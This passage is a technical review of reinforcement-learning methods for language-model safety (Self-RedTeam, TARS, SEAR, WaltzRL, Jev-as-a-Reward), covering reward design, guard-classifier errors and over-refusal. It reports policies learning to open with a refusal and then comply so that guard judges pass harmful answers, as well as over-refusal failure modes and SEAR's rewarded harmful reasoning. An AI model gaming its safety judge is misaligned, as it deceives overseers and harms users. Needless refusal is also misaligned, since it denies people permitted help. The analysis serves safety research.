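XSTest, StrongREJECT, DAN and OR-Bench have predefined labels, but these only mark which prompts are harmful. Something still has to judge whether each answer is harmful or a refusal, and the paper's appendix describes cutting answers to 512 tokens and sending them to a classifier. This weakens the remaining argument from Liu and colleagues, that the labels keep guard models out of the scoring. They also treat all the safety scores as WildGuard's when they argue from the classifier swap. Llama-3.1-8B's safe-response rate on StrongREJECT fell from 97.1% to 95.8%, so Self-RedTeam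 did not improve every result on these four tests, contrary to what Liu and colleagues claim.

Training and evaluation share more than the classifier. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released WildGuard, WildJailbreak and the evaluation suite as one toolkit. WildJailbreak supplied both the training prompts and one of the main tests, although from different parts of the dataset. WildGuardTest uses the same definition of harm as WildGuard. The Qwen models probably did improve, given their results on PAIR and AutoDAN, but the largest reductions come from tests closely related to the training. Liu and colleagues report no human labels that could show how large the improvement is.

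*MAGIC* does not fill this gap, because Wen and colleagues use Qwen3Guard both to train their models and, by default, to evaluate them, though they also compare its verdicts with GPT-4o's.

### What the safety theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues also analyse the two roles as players in a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They prove that, under certain conditions, the answering role responds safely to every possible prompt at a *Nash equilibrium*, a state in which neither player can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

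In the proof, an unsafe answer earns −1, a safe one earns at least 0, and a refusal always earns 0. Suppose one prompt drew an unsafe answer at equilibrium. The writer could then send that prompt every time, and the answering role would earn −1. But the answering role could refuse everything and earn 0, so this could not have been an equilibrium.

La Malfa and colleagues show that, under the same assumption about refusals, always refusing can also be an equilibrium. If the writer sends only prompts for which no answer can earn more than 0, the answering role gains nothing by answering instead of refusing, and the writer cannot lower the answering role's reward any further. A useless policy that refuses everything therefore satisfies the theorem. In practice, training includes harmless prompts and penalizes refusing them, which discourages this outcome.

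The reward used in training doesn't quite match the proof either. A refusal earns a + b if the prompt is harmful and a − b if it is harmless, while a harmful answer to a harmless prompt earns b − a. The proof still works if a is larger than b. If they are equal, refusing a harmless prompt and answering it harmfully both earn 0, so switching to refusals no longer increases the reward and the proof fails.

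Wen and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only in expectation. For example, if a policy answered some prompt harmfully 10% of the time and earned 0.5 for its other answers, its average reward on that prompt would be 0.35. Because this is above zero, the policy would count as safe on that prompt under the theorem. They use a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which the answering role must respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the writer never sends.

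*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) questions the zero-sum assumption because the two roles' aims are not exact opposites. It gives each role its own reward and has a judge compare pairs of answers, since absolute scores can be hard to calibrate.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not show that training will reach an equilibrium. Their 14-billion-parameter policy still gave harmful answers to 37.2% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, so it was evidently far from equilibrium.

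Even at equilibrium, "safe" means only that the judge gives the answer a reward of at least zero. A harmful answer that WildGuard passes counts as safe, and such errors can become more common during training. Self-play won't expose them, because the writer earns its reward only when WildGuard detects the failure. A missed harmful answer counts as a loss for the writer, so training steers it away from prompts that would reveal these errors.

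## TARS and SEAR: safety rewards for reasoning models

A reasoning model produces two texts for each prompt, the reasoning and the final answer, and a harmlessness term can score either or both. Self-RedTeam scored only the answer, while the Qwen Team required the reasoning to be safe as well. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) introduced TARS, which also scores only the answer. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) introduced a related method, SEAR, which rewards the policy for harmful reasoning followed by a safe answer.

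Both methods get their safety scores from OpenAI's Moderation API rather than from an open guard model. The API scores text from 0 to 1 in several categories of harm, such as harassment, hate and violence. Developers can query it but cannot download the model behind it. The rewards need only a number in that range, so a developer could use the probability from an open classifier instead, but the results might differ because classifiers differ so much in what they score as harmful.

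### What each choice rewards

The table shows the reward for four possible responses to a harmful prompt, if the scorer makes no mistakes.

| Reasoning | Answer | Answer scored alone | Both must be safe | SEAR: reasoning, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Safe | 1 | 1 | 0, 1 |
| Harmful | Safe | 1 | 0 | 0.3, 1 |
| Harmless | Harmful | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | 0 | 0 | 0.3, 0 |

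Even when the reward depends only on the answer, training applies it to every token of the response. Reasoning before a safe answer therefore becomes more likely, whether or not it contributed to that answer. A model can easily earn the full reward by settling on a refusal immediately and writing a few lines to justify it. Kim and Kumar call such reasoning a "rubber stamp".

Requiring safe reasoning prevents the policy from drafting a harmful plan before it refuses. But the policy may then refuse a suspicious request because one interpretation is harmful, without considering others. It could also learn to word harmful reasoning so that the classifier passes it.

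To see how current models reason, Kim and Kumar gave 1,000 harmful WildJailbreak prompts to four open models with 1.7 to 20 billion parameters. The Moderation API scored the reasoning and the answers separately. Most of the reasoning fell in the lowest of five harm bands, and more harmful reasoning tended to come with more harmful answers. Kim and Kumar conclude that these models either avoid unsafe ideas or fail to recover from them.

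The experiment does not rule out that the harmless reasoning influenced the answer. A model can consider a harmful interpretation in neutral language, and these prompts were harmful, so there was little ambiguity to resolve. A more direct test would change the reasoning and check whether the answer also changed.

The same choice affects evaluation. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) has Llama Guard assess the reasoning and answer together, while Kim and colleagues remove the reasoning before judging a TARS response. A response that drafts a harmful plan and then refuses could count as a successful attack in the first evaluation but not in the second.

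### TARS: one reward for harmful prompts and another for harmless ones

Let m(y) be the highest category score that the Moderation API gives answer y. The safety reward is

r_s = 1 if m(y) < 0.1
r_s = 1 − m(y) otherwise

Responses to harmful prompts receive the safety reward r_s, while responses to harmless prompts receive a helpfulness score between 0 and 1 from GRM, an open reward model. The reward is zero if the response lacks the required reasoning format.

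The 0.1 threshold keeps GRPO from favouring curt refusals over fuller safe answers just because the refusals have slightly lower harm scores. For example, a refusal that scores 0.01 and a fuller answer that scores 0.06 both receive a reward of 1.

Neither reward covers both qualities directly. A refusal, a useful safe alternative and an irrelevant remark all get the maximum score on harmful prompts. The Moderation API may also miss some harms. For example, one training prompt asks for a strategy to steal intellectual property, and a calmly worded plan might score low for harassment, hate and violence.

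Training has two stages:

1. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on about 3,600 examples of reasoning and answers that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 1,000 harmful prompts. Unlike the developers of filtered reasoning datasets, they did not require every example to be safe. They kept this stage short so that the model would still produce varied responses.
2. They trained the result with GRPO on 2,000 prompts, sampling eight responses to each. Harmful prompts came from WildJailbreak, Nvidia's Aegis dataset and automated attacks on the fine-tuned model. Half of the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, and half were OR-Bench prompts that only sound harmful.

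They trained separate policies with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% harmful prompts. In early runs with only harmful prompts, the reward soon levelled off, responses became much shorter, and the policy refused harmless requests too. The Qwen Team's classifier-only policy failed in much the same way.

Kim and colleagues also tried scoring answers to harmful prompts with GRM instead of the Moderation API. The resulting policies had a similar trade-off between safety and over-refusal, but covered a narrower range. A general reward model could therefore largely replace the safety scorer in this setting, although the separate safety scorer let them train more cautious policies.

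### How well TARS worked

To measure safety, Kim and colleagues ran four automated attacks using HarmBench's 400 harmful requests and scored the answers with HarmBench's classifier. To measure over-refusal, they used XSTest's safe prompts and StrongREJECT's evaluator. Neither the classifier nor the evaluator supplied a training reward, so the results measure more than how well the models satisfy the Moderation API.

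At similar levels of safety, TARS refused fewer harmless prompts than supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation or reinforcement learning without reasoning. All these methods used the same prompts and similar amounts of compute. Reinforcement learning without reasoning also did better than supervised fine-tuning with reasoning, so reasoning alone does not explain the gains. Increasing the share of harmful prompts made TARS safer but made it refuse more often and reason more briefly. Refusal rates, including the starting model's, appear only in charts.

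The paper gives exact safety figures, as percentages, for two attacks on policies trained with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. GCG uses the model's gradients to find a string of characters to add to the request. Here, the string was meant to control the start of the model's reasoning. PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request.

| Attack | Policy | Responses that finished reasoning | Attacks resisted when reasoning finished |
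|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Supervised fine-tuning | 91.9 | 82.7 |
| | TARS | 68.7 | 92.8 |
| PAIR | Supervised fine-tuning | 94.8 | 73.0 |
| | TARS | 99.9 | 94.5 |

When a response never finished its reasoning, the judge read the whole response. In those cases, TARS resisted 83.8% of attacks and the fine-tuned policy resisted 78.9%. If these figures refer to GCG, as the discussion implies, GCG succeeded overall about 10% of the time against TARS and about 18% against the fine-tuned policy.

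These rates exclude harmful content in finished reasoning. Under GCG attacks, TARS sometimes wrote a harmful answer in place of its reasoning, then gave a safe final answer. The judge scored only the final answer, so these attacks counted as failures.

Kim and colleagues argue that TARS adapts its reasoning to the prompt. On Sorry-Bench, a set of potentially unsafe requests, it averaged 290 reasoning tokens for hate speech and 457 for advice that requires a qualified professional. Its answers to the advice requests were also much longer, so the extra reasoning may reflect longer answers as much as harder decisions.

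The TARS researchers also compared the models' internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts before any reasoning. Carnegie Mellon University's *TARS* project page gives the margin between the two groups as 2.21 for TARS and 0.88 for reinforcement learning without reasoning. This is weak evidence because the margins come from two-dimensional projections, which can distort distances. If the difference is real, TARS partly distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones before it reasons. We would also expect this if the reasoning merely justified a decision already made.

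### SEAR: opposite rewards for reasoning and answers

SEAR starts from TARS's 1.5-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning and applies a different reward during GRPO. For reasoning z and answer y to a harmful prompt, the rewards are

r_h = min(m(z), 0.3)
r_s = 1 − m(y)

The first rewards harmful reasoning up to a score of 0.3, and the second rewards a safe answer. Kim and Kumar hope that exploring the harmful interpretation will help the policy tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, so it refuses only when necessary.

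Half of the training prompts are harmful and half are harmless. Most of the harmless ones are ordinary instructions, with 10% from OR-Bench. The reward for a response to a harmless prompt is the average of a helpfulness score from the Skywork reward model and a score from GPT-5-mini for not refusing. Training never directly rewards harmful reasoning on harmless prompts, so any benefit on those prompts must carry over from training on the harmful ones.

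The hard part is applying two opposing rewards to one response. The simplest method adds them and uses the total for every token. The table compares this method with keeping the rewards separate, treating the four responses from the first table as one GRPO group.

| Reasoning | Answer | Advantage from the total, all tokens | Separate advantage, reasoning | Separate advantage, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
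| Harmless | Safe | +0.67 | −1 | +1 |
| Harmful | Safe | +1.25 | +1 | +1 |
| Harmless | Harmful | −1.25 | −1 | −1 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −0.67 | +1 | −1 |

With the total, the safe answer in the first row makes harmless reasoning more likely, and the harmful answer in the last row makes harmful reasoning less likely. Separate advantages avoid this by applying each reward only to the text it scores.

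Kim and Kumar tested three versions:

- **Total reward:** the reasoning became more and more harmful, including on harmless prompts, where the answers also became less helpful. The answers to harmful prompts had quickly become safe, so differences in reasoning then determined most of the reward.
- **Total reward with filtering:** when they skipped responses whose answers already had the maximum safety score, the reasoning became less harmful instead. Harmful reasoning and harmful answers tended to occur together, so training against one reduced the other.
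- **Separate rewards:** the reasoning became more harmful without running out of control, and the answers stayed safe. This version became SEAR. It also skips responses whose answer advantage is zero.

The published answer reward lacks TARS's 0.1 threshold. Without it, two safe answers would rarely get exactly the same score, so the final filter would seldom apply, and GRPO could again favour refusals because their harm scores are slightly lower. Kim and Kumar may have kept the threshold in practice, since they describe some answers as reaching the maximum safety score.

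### How much SEAR improved on TARS

Kim and Kumar combine two measures into one score. Safety is the share of PAIR and GCG attacks with HarmBench requests that fail. Compliance is the average share of harmless prompts answered on XSTest, Fortress and FalseReject, as judged by StrongREJECT's evaluator. Fortress contains requests related to national security, and FalseReject is another over-refusal test. For safety S and compliance C, both between 0 and 1, the score is

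√((S² + C²) / 2)

The chart plots safety and compliance separately, but the paper gives exact figures only for the combined score. The last column below shows the lowest possible value for either rate, assuming the other is 100%.

| Policy | Combined score | Lowest possible safety or compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, reward for the answer only | 0.892 | 77% |
| TARS, 7B | 0.909 | 81% |
| 1.5B, total reward | 0.910 | 81% |
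| SEAR, 1.5B | 0.930 | 85% |

SEAR had the best score in a comparison that also included SafeChain and Self-RedTeam. The first row is the fairest baseline because it is a rerun of TARS's approach with SEAR's data and reward models. Kim and Kumar averaged the weights of four training runs for each of the three 1.5-billion-parameter policies. About half of the improvement over the baseline came from adding the reward for harmful reasoning, even in the version that assigned it badly, and the rest came from separating the rewards.

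The combined score is a poor measure of balance because it favours policies with one very high rate and one lower one. A policy that refused everything would have a safety rate of 100% and a compliance rate of 0%, yet it would score 0.71, slightly more than the 0.70 for a policy with 70% on both. The scores alone therefore don't show that SEAR refuses fewer harmless requests than TARS.

Kim and Kumar also tested whether SEAR could recover from harmful reasoning that it had not written. A different model, with its refusals removed, wrote the first few sentences of the reasoning, and each tested model continued from there. The table gives answer safety from 0 to 1 on two sets of harmful prompts.

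| Model | ClearHarm | Fortress |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.610 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3, 32B | 0.752 | 0.659 |
| 1.5B, reward for the answer only | 0.869 | 0.769 |
| 1.5B, total reward | 0.894 | 0.798 |
| SEAR, 1.5B | 0.901 | 0.815 |

The Moderation API scored these answers, so any errors in the training reward also affect the scores. SEAR did best, but training on answer safety alone produced most of the gain over the Qwen3 models.

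This experiment also weakens the argument that SEAR's reasoning guides its answers. A policy that ignored its reasoning and always refused harmful prompts would do very well. Kim and Kumar had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate how relevant SEAR's and TARS's reasoning was to the prompt, and the two scored about the same. But reasoning can be relevant to the prompt without affecting the answer. A better test would be to replace the reasoning on harmless prompts and measure the effect on refusals.

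### Harmful text in the reasoning

One objection to SEAR is that someone may read the model's reasoning. In one of Kim and Kumar's examples, the prompt gives instructions for blackmail. The model reasons through how to obtain explicit images and threaten the victim, then refuses in its final answer. Many chatbots display their reasoning, and software that uses a model may store that reasoning or pass it to another system.

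Kim and Kumar reply that they care "primarily about the safety and helpfulness of the *final answer*", and value harmful reasoning only if it improves that answer. They cap the reward for harmful reasoning at 0.3 to avoid encouraging excessive harm. They also argue that attackers can already force harmful reasoning on a model, so the model needs to learn to recover. In their ethics statement, they acknowledge that the reasoning could be harmful and describe the work as solely for research.

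The reply is reasonable if nobody sees the reasoning, but it does not make SEAR suitable for general release. A company that hosts the model can hide its reasoning, but anyone who runs a downloaded copy can read all of it. The cap limits the reward, not the harm, and the total-reward version became increasingly harmful despite it. A score of 0.3 also earns SEAR's reasoning the maximum reward, whereas TARS would deduct 30% of the reward from an answer with that score.

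Rewarding harmful reasoning would also make the model harder to monitor, because a classifier that checked the reasoning would flag responses that end safely. SEAR's advantage over the answer-only policy after forced harmful reasoning was 3 to 5 percentage points, which is modest given these drawbacks.

### WaltzRL: feedback from a second model

WaltzRL puts the safety reasoning in a separate model and does take its safety labels from an open classifier. In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one model to answer users and another to review its answers. The reviewer reasons about the answer, labels whether it is unsafe or an over-refusal, and writes feedback. If the reviewer finds a problem, the first model revises its answer using the feedback, without seeing the reasoning or labels.

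WildGuard labels whether each answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal, and the prompt's harm label comes from the dataset. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it is neither harmful nor a refusal of a harmless prompt, and 0 otherwise. Unlike Self-RedTeam's reward, this one is the same whether the model refuses a harmful request or offers a safe alternative.

The reviewer's reward is

R = 0.65 · D · L + 0.25 · L + 0.1 · F

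D is the change in the answer's reward after revision, L is 1 if both of the reviewer's labels match the correct ones, and F is 1 if the reviewer's output has the right format. A reviewer that correctly identifies a refusal as unnecessary and gets the other model to answer safely receives a reward of 1. If its labels are right but the revision fails, it receives 0.35.

Both models started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training data were 10,000 WildJailbreak attacks and 10,000 harmless OR-Bench prompts. Zhang and colleagues first trained only the reviewer on half of the prompts, then trained both models on the rest without the 0.25 · L term. The table gives results in percentages, all judged by WildGuard.

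| System | WildJailbreak attacks succeeding | Fortress attacks succeeding | OR-Bench harmless prompts refused | Fortress harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 39.0 | 40.4 | 45.3 | 6.0 |
| With Llama Guard 4 as a filter | 16.0 | 11.0 | 48.7 | 11.0 |
| Trained without a reviewer | 13.2 | 22.8 | 11.9 | 5.2 |
| Trained without a reviewer, plus Llama Guard 4 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 20.7 | 9.2 |
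| Untrained reviewer | 19.4 | 17.0 | 18.3 | 7.0 |
| WaltzRL | 4.6 | 6.2 | 9.9 | 5.4 |

WaltzRL had the lowest attack success rates without the extra refusals that Llama Guard 4 caused. However, most of the drop in over-refusal came from the basic reward, since training without a reviewer already cut OR-Bench refusals from 45.3% to 11.9%. The reviewer mainly reduced successful attacks. General ability hardly changed, with accuracy going from 68.0% to 68.1% on MMLU and from 34.8% to 33.8% on GPQA.

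The content of the feedback also mattered. Zhang and colleagues replaced the reviewer with a fixed sentence, based on the correct labels, that told the untrained answering model to be safer or to stop refusing. The model still refused 28.2% of the OR-Bench prompts, perhaps because an instruction to answer a suspicious request is less persuasive without an explanation.

One weakness is that the second training stage gives the reviewer no incentive to leave good answers alone, because it earns 0.1 whether it approves or flags them. If it correctly approves one, no revision follows and D is zero. If it wrongly flags one, L is zero, which cancels any penalty for making the answer worse. The reviewer intervened on 43.1% of OR-Bench prompts after this stage, up from 29.9%, but on only 6.7% of ordinary AlpacaEval requests.

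WaltzRL's advantage over Llama Guard 4 may be smaller than it appears, because WildGuard provided both the training labels and the test results. WaltzRL was trained to meet WildGuard's definition of harm, while Llama Guard 4 uses Meta's. The over-refusal gains on OR-Bench may not fully carry over to prompts from other sources, because training used other OR-Bench prompts. On Fortress, which Zhang and colleagues did not use for training, refusals of harmless prompts fell only from 6.0% to 5.4%.

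## WildGuard and Jev: what happens to a judge's errors during training

Safety classifiers miss some harmful answers. Training can make these misses rarer or more common, and a fall in total harm doesn't show which has happened. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tracked the misses while training Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO, with Jev, a commercial judge, as the reward. They repeated the Llama training with WildGuard instead of Jev.

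The company TypeSafe released Jev in early access in September 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026). Developers can query it but cannot download it. Jev answers a fixed question about a text with a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation, which makes it cheap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared judges at grading answers against rubrics and found that general-purpose language models cost 16 to 325 times as much as Jev.

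### Two ways to count what a judge misses

For each answer, Jev gives a probability p that the answer is harmful. The closer p is to 0 or 1, the more confident the verdict. Lee and colleagues set the threshold for a confident verdict at 93%, the lowest at which Jev's confident verdicts were at least 95% accurate on 100 human-labelled answers. Jev therefore confidently judges an answer harmless when p is below 0.07.

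A *confident miss* is a harmful answer that the judge passes as safe with high confidence. Confident misses matter most when developers send only uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge, because they never get a second check.

Confident misses can be counted as a share of the harmful answers or of all answers to harmful prompts. The table shows three invented cases, each with 1,000 answers to harmful prompts.

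| | Before training | After training, case A | After training, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 100 | 30 | 80 |
| Confident misses among them | 15 | 6 | 30 |
| Confident misses as a share of harmful answers | 15% | 20% | 37.5% |
| Confident misses as a share of all answers | 1.5% | 0.6% | 3.0% |

In case A, the first share rises even though the policy writes fewer confident misses. Training has removed 72% of the other harmful answers but only 60% of the confident misses, so confident misses make up more of the remaining harmful answers. Lee and colleagues call this concentration. In case B, total harm has also fallen, but the number of confident misses has doubled. They call this escape and recommend rejecting a judge or reward when the second share rises significantly.

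Measuring both shares requires something other than the training judge to decide which answers are harmful. Lee and colleagues used two reference judges that played no part in the reward: the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, with "controversial" answers counted as safe, and gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight general-purpose model. Their verdicts agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.56 to 0.62.

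### What three judges miss before training

Before any training, Lee and colleagues tested Jev, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on WildGuardTest, where human annotators had labelled 267 answers harmful. Jev's threshold left 19.4% of its verdicts uncertain, so they also treated the least confident 19.4% of each other model's verdicts as uncertain. The last column repeats the comparison with 30% of verdicts treated as uncertain.

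| Judge | Confident misses | Share of the 267 harmful answers | Confident false alarms | Share missed with 30% uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 30 | 11.2% | 0 | 5.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 29 | 10.9% | 4 | 7.5% |
| WildGuard | 33 | 12.4% | 1 | 9.7% |

WildGuard missed more harmful answers than the other two judges, even on its own developers' test. All three erred mainly by passing harmful answers, so a policy trained against any of them can gain more reward from harmful answers that look safe than it can lose from false alarms.

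The three also miss many of the same answers. Of the 30 answers that Jev confidently missed, Llama Guard 3 missed 15 and WildGuard missed 16. If their errors were independent, each would have missed about three or four. Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar overlap in rubric grading. On the items that Jev got wrong with the most confidence, 96.0% of the verdicts from three general-purpose models repeated Jev's answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. A second judge therefore catches far fewer of the first one's mistakes than you would expect from its accuracy.

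Raising the confidence threshold to 99% cut Jev's confident misses to 1.9% of the harmful answers, but 63% of all verdicts then counted as uncertain and would need another judge.

TypeSafe also updates Jev, and an update could change its errors mid-project. Lee and colleagues rescored 4,324 test items with the next version for $0.14. The new version had 29 confident misses instead of 30, and its verdicts matched the old ones on at least 98% of items in every dataset.

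### Training against Jev's probability

The training prompts were 40% harmful, 30% harmless but suspicious-looking, and 30% ordinary instructions. At each of 300 steps, the policy wrote eight answers to each of 32 prompts. The reward was

r = 1 − p(harmful) for a harmful prompt
r = 1 − p(refusal) for any other prompt

with Jev supplying both probabilities. Like Self-RedTeam's reward, this one has no measure of helpfulness.

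Lee and colleagues ran each version twice with different random seeds, which changed the order of the prompts, and compared the first 50 steps with the second half of training. The first Llama run followed the pattern of case A. Qwen3Guard flagged 10.3% of the answers to harmful prompts early on and 3.0% later. Confident misses fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all answers to harmful prompts, but rose from 14.3% to 18.1% of the flagged answers.

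By Qwen3Guard's verdicts, all 11 runs that used Jev's probability had fewer confident misses at the end than at the start, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. These runs included some with other learning settings and some with a helpfulness score. By gpt-oss's verdicts, confident misses fell in ten of the 11. Llama was trained against one version of Jev and Qwen against the next, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the version from that of the policy, but the direction of change was the same for both models.

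### WildGuard as the reward

For the WildGuard runs, Lee and colleagues kept the reward formula and took both probabilities from WildGuard. The table gives the results after 300 steps. StrongREJECT scores run from 0 to 1, with more harmful answers scoring higher, and OR-Bench-Hard is the set of 1,319 difficult harmless prompts. On AlpacaEval, gpt-oss compared each answer with the starting model's, so a 50% win rate would mean no change.

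| Test | Starting Llama model | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attacks succeeding | 28.7% | 4.0% | 6.3% |
| StrongREJECT score | 0.018 | 0.046 | 0.031 |
| XSTest safe prompts refused | 8.0% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| OR-Bench-Hard prompts refused | 28.7% | 59.1% | 19.6% |
| AlpacaEval win rate against the starting model | – | 40.3% | 45.2% |

Both policies did worse than the starting model on StrongREJECT, although training looked like a clear success on HarmBench. The StrongREJECT scores are still low, and the increase in the first run is equivalent to about nine more fully harmful answers to the 313 prompts. Helpfulness also fell in both runs.

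The two runs had opposite effects on over-refusal. The starting model refused about 380 of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, while one trained policy refused about 780 and the other about 260. Lee and colleagues changed only the random seed between runs, so a researcher with just one of them would report either that WildGuard doubles over-refusal or that it cuts it by a third. On XSTest, the two policies had identical refusal rates.

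The results also depended on when training stopped. After 100 steps, HarmBench attacks succeeded against the first policy 38.3% of the time, more often than against the starting model, and the policy's AlpacaEval win rate was 56.6%. As training continued, the policy became safer but less helpful.

The reference judges disagreed about what happened to WildGuard's confident misses. WildGuard gives more extreme probabilities than Jev, so the same rule for choosing a threshold set WildGuard's at 99% confidence.

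| Reference judge | Run | Confident misses among harmful answers | Confident misses among all answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | First | 3.1% → 55.2% | 0.27% → 0.21% |
| | Second | 1.5% → 33.0% | 0.16% → 0.21% |
| gpt-oss | First | 9.7% → 66.0% | 0.95% → 2.01% |
| | Second | 8.7% → 58.5% | 1.18% → 1.54% |

The amount of confidently missed harm hardly changed when judged by Qwen3Guard. When judged by gpt-oss, it doubled in the first run, a statistically significant rise, and increased less clearly in the second. The total share of harmful answers is the last column divided by the one before it. Judged by gpt-oss, this share fell from about 10% to 3% in the first run. The policy became safer overall, but WildGuard confidently passed two thirds of the remaining harm.

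Most of the answers that account for the rise begin with a refusal and then provide what the user asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of these 310 answers unsafe. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that refusal wording sways the verdicts of guard models in general, and WildGuard's most of all. A policy rewarded by WildGuard could therefore earn nearly full reward by opening with an apology and then complying.

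If gpt-oss is right about these answers, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard share a weakness that training can exploit. Swapping one for the other, as Self-RedTeam did to answer the charge of reward hacking, would not reveal this weakness. Scores from StrongREJECT's separate grader support gpt-oss's judgments. However, nobody checked the 310 answers by hand, and gpt-oss may have flagged some that were harmless.

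WildGuard and Jev had almost the same F1 on WildGuardTest (76.3 and 76.8), so overall accuracy doesn't explain why only WildGuard showed this problem under a probability reward. One possible reason is overconfidence. Lee and colleagues found that WildGuard's probabilities differed from the actual frequency of harm by an average of 5.6 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for Jev. If WildGuard gives a disguised harmful answer nearly the same probability as a plain refusal, its probability adds little to a yes-or-no verdict on the answers where a finer signal would help.

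### Probabilities against yes-or-no verdicts

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of the finer signal directly, though only on Llama. They kept Jev as the judge but gave answers to harmful prompts a reward of 1 if p was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The figures below for harmful answers and confident misses come from Qwen3Guard, and both are shares of all answers to harmful prompts.

| Reward | Run | Harmful answers | Confident misses | HarmBench attacks succeeding at the end |
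|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | First | 10.3% → 3.0% | 1.48% → 0.54% | 4.0% |
| | Second | 13.9% → 4.0% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 15.3% |
| Yes or no | First | 17.1% → 16.5% | 2.41% → 3.93% | 16.3% |
| | Second | 19.5% → 12.4% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 16.7% |

With yes-or-no rewards, confident misses rose significantly in both runs, and they also rose when gpt-oss was the judge. Yet HarmBench attacks succeeded much less often against the trained models than against the starting model, where 28.7% succeeded, and one of the probability-reward runs ended with a success rate almost as high as the yes-or-no runs. A developer who relied on HarmBench would have accepted both the yes-or-no and the probability rewards.

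GRPO's arithmetic helps to explain the difference. Suppose Jev flags one of eight answers. With yes-or-no rewards, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the flagged answer gets an advantage of

(0 − 0.875) / 0.33 ≈ −2.65

and each of the others gets +0.38. (Some software uses a slightly different standard deviation, which gives −2.47.) Groups with equal rewards teach the policy nothing, and on Llama these made up 92% of the groups for harmful prompts under yes-or-no rewards, compared with 70% to 75% under probability rewards. With about 13 harmful prompts per step, the policy learned from roughly one of them at a time instead of three or four.

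Under yes-or-no rewards, a harmful answer that the judge confidently passes gets the same reward as a refusal. The next table shows an invented group in which Jev passes all eight answers.

| Answer | Probability of harm | Advantage, yes-or-no reward | Advantage, probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six refusals | 0.01 | 0 | +0.54 each |
| Careful, safe answer | 0.03 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Harmful answer | 0.05 | 0 | −2.33 |

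The harmful answer is a confident miss, but Jev still gives it a slightly higher probability of harm than the refusals. GRPO divides by the group's tiny standard deviation, which turns that slight difference into a large penalty for the harmful answer. This is probably why training on Jev's probability made confident misses rarer. The same division also penalises the careful, safe answer. TARS's threshold of 0.1 would prevent that, but it would also give full reward to the harmful answer in this table.

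Lee and colleagues' further explanation is that yes-or-no rewards give an "oversized" signal. In groups with any signal, the rewards had a standard deviation of about 0.41 with yes-or-no verdicts and 0.06 with probabilities. But GRPO divides by this standard deviation, as Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes for the software they used, so the difference in scale largely cancels before it reaches the policy.

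The division also gives extra weight to the easiest and hardest prompts, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) pointed out. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the weight in large groups is 1/√(q(1 − q)), where q is the chance of a successful answer. The weight is 2 when q is 50% and about 10 when q is 99%, so a policy that is already mostly safe learns a lot from each rare failure that the judge detects. The usual fix is to subtract the mean without dividing, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains. The harmful answer in the group above would then get −0.03, compared with −0.875 for a single flagged answer under yes-or-no rewards. This would remove almost all the pressure on confident misses and much of the pressure towards refusal. Lee and colleagues did not test this fix, or a reward with three or five levels.

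It is also unclear whether yes-or-no rewards cause the same problem with other judges. Lee and colleagues had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, give yes-or-no verdicts on all answers to harmful prompts. Confident misses rose in both Llama runs, though not significantly, and fell in both Qwen runs. The increases on Llama were largest for medical and mental-health prompts. With Jev's yes-or-no verdicts, confident misses rose by 5.2 and 6.7 percentage points on these prompts, but by little more than 1 point on the rest. Lee and colleagues looked for this pattern only after training, and a check with gpt-oss did not confirm it.

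The Qwen Team's classifier-only reward and WaltzRL's reward also turned safety labels into ones and zeros, so confident misses could have become more common in those experiments without lowering the measured safety.

### Helpfulness and over-refusal

Training on Jev's probability made both policies much less helpful. On ordinary requests, the Llama policies' average answer shrank from 444 tokens to 183 and 283, and Qwen's from 432 to 171 and 221. In another version, Lee and colleagues asked Jev to rate each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. For every prompt that was not harmful, the reward became

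r = h / 4 − p(refusal)

where h is the expected rating. Jev's ratings are a rough guide to quality. On 300 pairs of answers, they favoured the one that the dataset marked as better 77% of the time.

The next table compares the rewards after 300 steps. All figures are percentages, with a slash separating the first and second runs. The last two rows for each policy use gpt-4o-mini as a second judge for answers to harmful prompts.

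| Policy | Reward | HarmBench attacks succeeding | OR-Bench-Hard prompts refused | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, 8B | None (starting model) | 28.7 | 28.7 | – |
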